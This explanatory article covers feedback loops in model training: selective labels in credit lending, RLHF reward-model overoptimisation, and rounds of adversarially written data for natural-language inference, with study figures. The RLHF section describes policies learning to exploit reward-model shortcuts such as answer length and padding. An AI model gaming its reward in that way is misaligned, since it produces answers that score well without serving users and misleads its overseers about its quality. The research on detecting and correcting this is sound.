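A bank sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it lends to. A deployed model can therefore distort its training data even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study this problem, known as selective labels, in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*.

They prove that retraining on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far from the correct one as the allowed weights permit. In their example, every applicant would repay. A feature x is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the rest. The model predicts a repayment probability of σ(θx), where θ is between 0 and some maximum B. With all the labels, the best choice is θ = 0, because any larger value makes most applicants look risky. But suppose a bank has deployed a model with any positive θ and accepts applicants whose score θx is at least zero. It lends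 only to those with x = +1, who all repay, so retraining raises θ to B. If B = 3, the model gives the other 90% a repayment probability of 5%. The example is extreme, partly because the model has no constant term, which would let it predict that everyone repays.

In the four-round example, the problem is less extreme because selective labels hide only part of the change. Suppose the label is +1 for applicants who would repay, and the bank lends to everyone with S = +1. In round 4, only 10% of these borrowers repay, so the bank soon learns that S = +1 is no longer a good sign. But it gets no labels for the applicants it rejects, so it can't learn that 90% of them would have repaid.

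Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious form of retraining. For each rejected applicant, the developer specifies an interval that should contain the true repayment probability, and training minimises an upper bound on the loss over that interval. The developer calculates the interval from the repayment probabilities of similar people whom the bank accepted in any earlier round. For example, suppose the probability can change by at most 0.15 per unit of distance between applicants. If an accepted applicant two units away had a probability of 0.5, the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

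Let κ be the largest difference between one such update and an update with all the labels. If ρ < 1, the models end up within κ/(1 − ρ) of the model that would be stable with all the labels, but may keep moving within that distance. κ is smaller when the bank rejects fewer people and when the intervals are narrower.

In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants per round, the average width of the intervals fell to about 0.08 over 400 rounds. The method ended closer to the full-label stable model than any other method tested without full labels. Training on accepted cases alone and a method that reuses data from earlier deployments both ended further away.

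In the main experiments, the developer is assumed to know the limit of 0.15, which can't be estimated from accepted cases alone. Setting it 50% too low brought the model closer to the target (a distance of 0.159 instead of 0.212) and left the loss unchanged at 0.336, even though the intervals might then miss the true probabilities. In a further experiment, the researchers estimated the limit from a small group of applicants accepted at random. A bank that did this would also get some representative labels that it could train on directly.

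### Reward models and the policies trained against them

This kind of feedback also occurs when developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, the policy learns to exploit it.

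Length is one example. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 65% of the first pairs, because longer answers tend to be more complete. A reward model that learns this correlation will push the policy towards long answers. Once every answer is long and padded, people might prefer the longer of two answers only half the time. A reward model that used length alone would give it a weight of log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 if trained on the first pairs, 0 if trained on the new ones, and 0.30 if trained on an equal mixture.

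*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats the problem as covariate shift. People's preferences between two given answers stay the same, but the policy produces different answers. The shift does harm because the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so its best fit for the old answers is not its best fit for the new ones, even with unlimited data.

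Their remedy reuses the old comparisons and weights each one by the joint probability of its two answers under the new policy, divided by their joint probability under the old one. If each answer has become twice as likely, the comparison counts four times as much. This improved the final policies on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new labels. However, the error bound grows with the largest weight, so the method becomes less reliable when the new policy's typical answers were rare in the old data.

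The alternative is to collect new comparisons and refit the reward model in every round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. The reward models trained on its judgments had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Each round used judgments on 1,000 instructions. Most results cover eight random seeds.

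The refitted reward models agreed more closely with the gold model each round, though most methods gained little after the third round. In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero when training moved the policy too far from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even when training moved them that far.

Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. By the fourth round, this meant using four times as much data as training on the newest comparisons alone. When Wolf and colleagues kept the amount of data constant and sampled equally from all rounds, the advantage over using only the newest data was slight. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more data rather than from including older rounds.

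Restarting the policy mattered more. The reward model started from the same weights in every round, but the policy could either restart from the original model or continue from the previous round. Policies that continued did not recover from early exploitation of the reward model, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted improved in every round, even though the comparisons were combined in the same way. Starting from a mixture of the old and new weights gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of continued training partly to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to improve them.

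We would expect these results if shortcuts such as length lost their value once the policy had exploited them. But the experiment did not measure which features the reward models used, and more data could have improved them in other ways. The gold model may also have shortcuts of its own, which the experiment would count as genuine preferences. The convergence theorem does not apply here either. As Wolf and colleagues point out, a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy, so the distribution map is generally not ε-sensitive.

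### Examples written to defeat the current model

Developers can also create feedback on purpose, by paying people to write examples that the current model gets wrong. If the model relies only on a shortcut S, it errs exactly where S disagrees with the label. Its error rate on the new data is therefore the share of examples where S and the label disagree. At 50%, S carries no information about the label, and at higher rates the correlation between them reverses.

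Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran the longest early test of this approach, with 20 rounds, in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. The task was to decide whether a sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from a passage. Workers wrote 550 hypotheses per round about ten passages, and other workers checked the labels. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all of that group's data so far.

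Training on ordinary examples gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, a model trained on the third group's examples had an accuracy of 84.4% on a test set that experts had written without trying to fool a model. It made 26% fewer errors than a model trained on ordinary examples, but was still less accurate than people, who scored 93.2%.

The researchers also measured two known shortcuts. Models can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone, and they tend to predict that a hypothesis follows from the passage if most of its words appear there. The table also gives the figures expected if the shortcuts carried no information, calculated from the overall share of each label.

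| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy from always guessing the commoner label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Hypothesis follows, when most words are shared | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Hypothesis follows, all examples | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% |

In the third group's data, word overlap raised the chance that the hypothesis follows by only 2 points, compared with 13 in the ordinary data. Clues in the hypothesis alone remained almost as useful, improving on guessing by 15 points in the third group's data and 17 in the ordinary data. Their accuracy fell from 75.4% to 69.7% partly because the labels were more evenly balanced.

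The figures pool all 20 rounds, so they don't show when each shortcut weakened or whether others took its place. Wallace and colleagues also didn't test directly whether the trained models had stopped using these shortcuts. On HANS, a separate test built to expose reliance on cues such as word overlap, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they started from. That model had learned from large older datasets, and roughly 7,000 new examples based on ten passages were apparently too few to change how it handled other texts.
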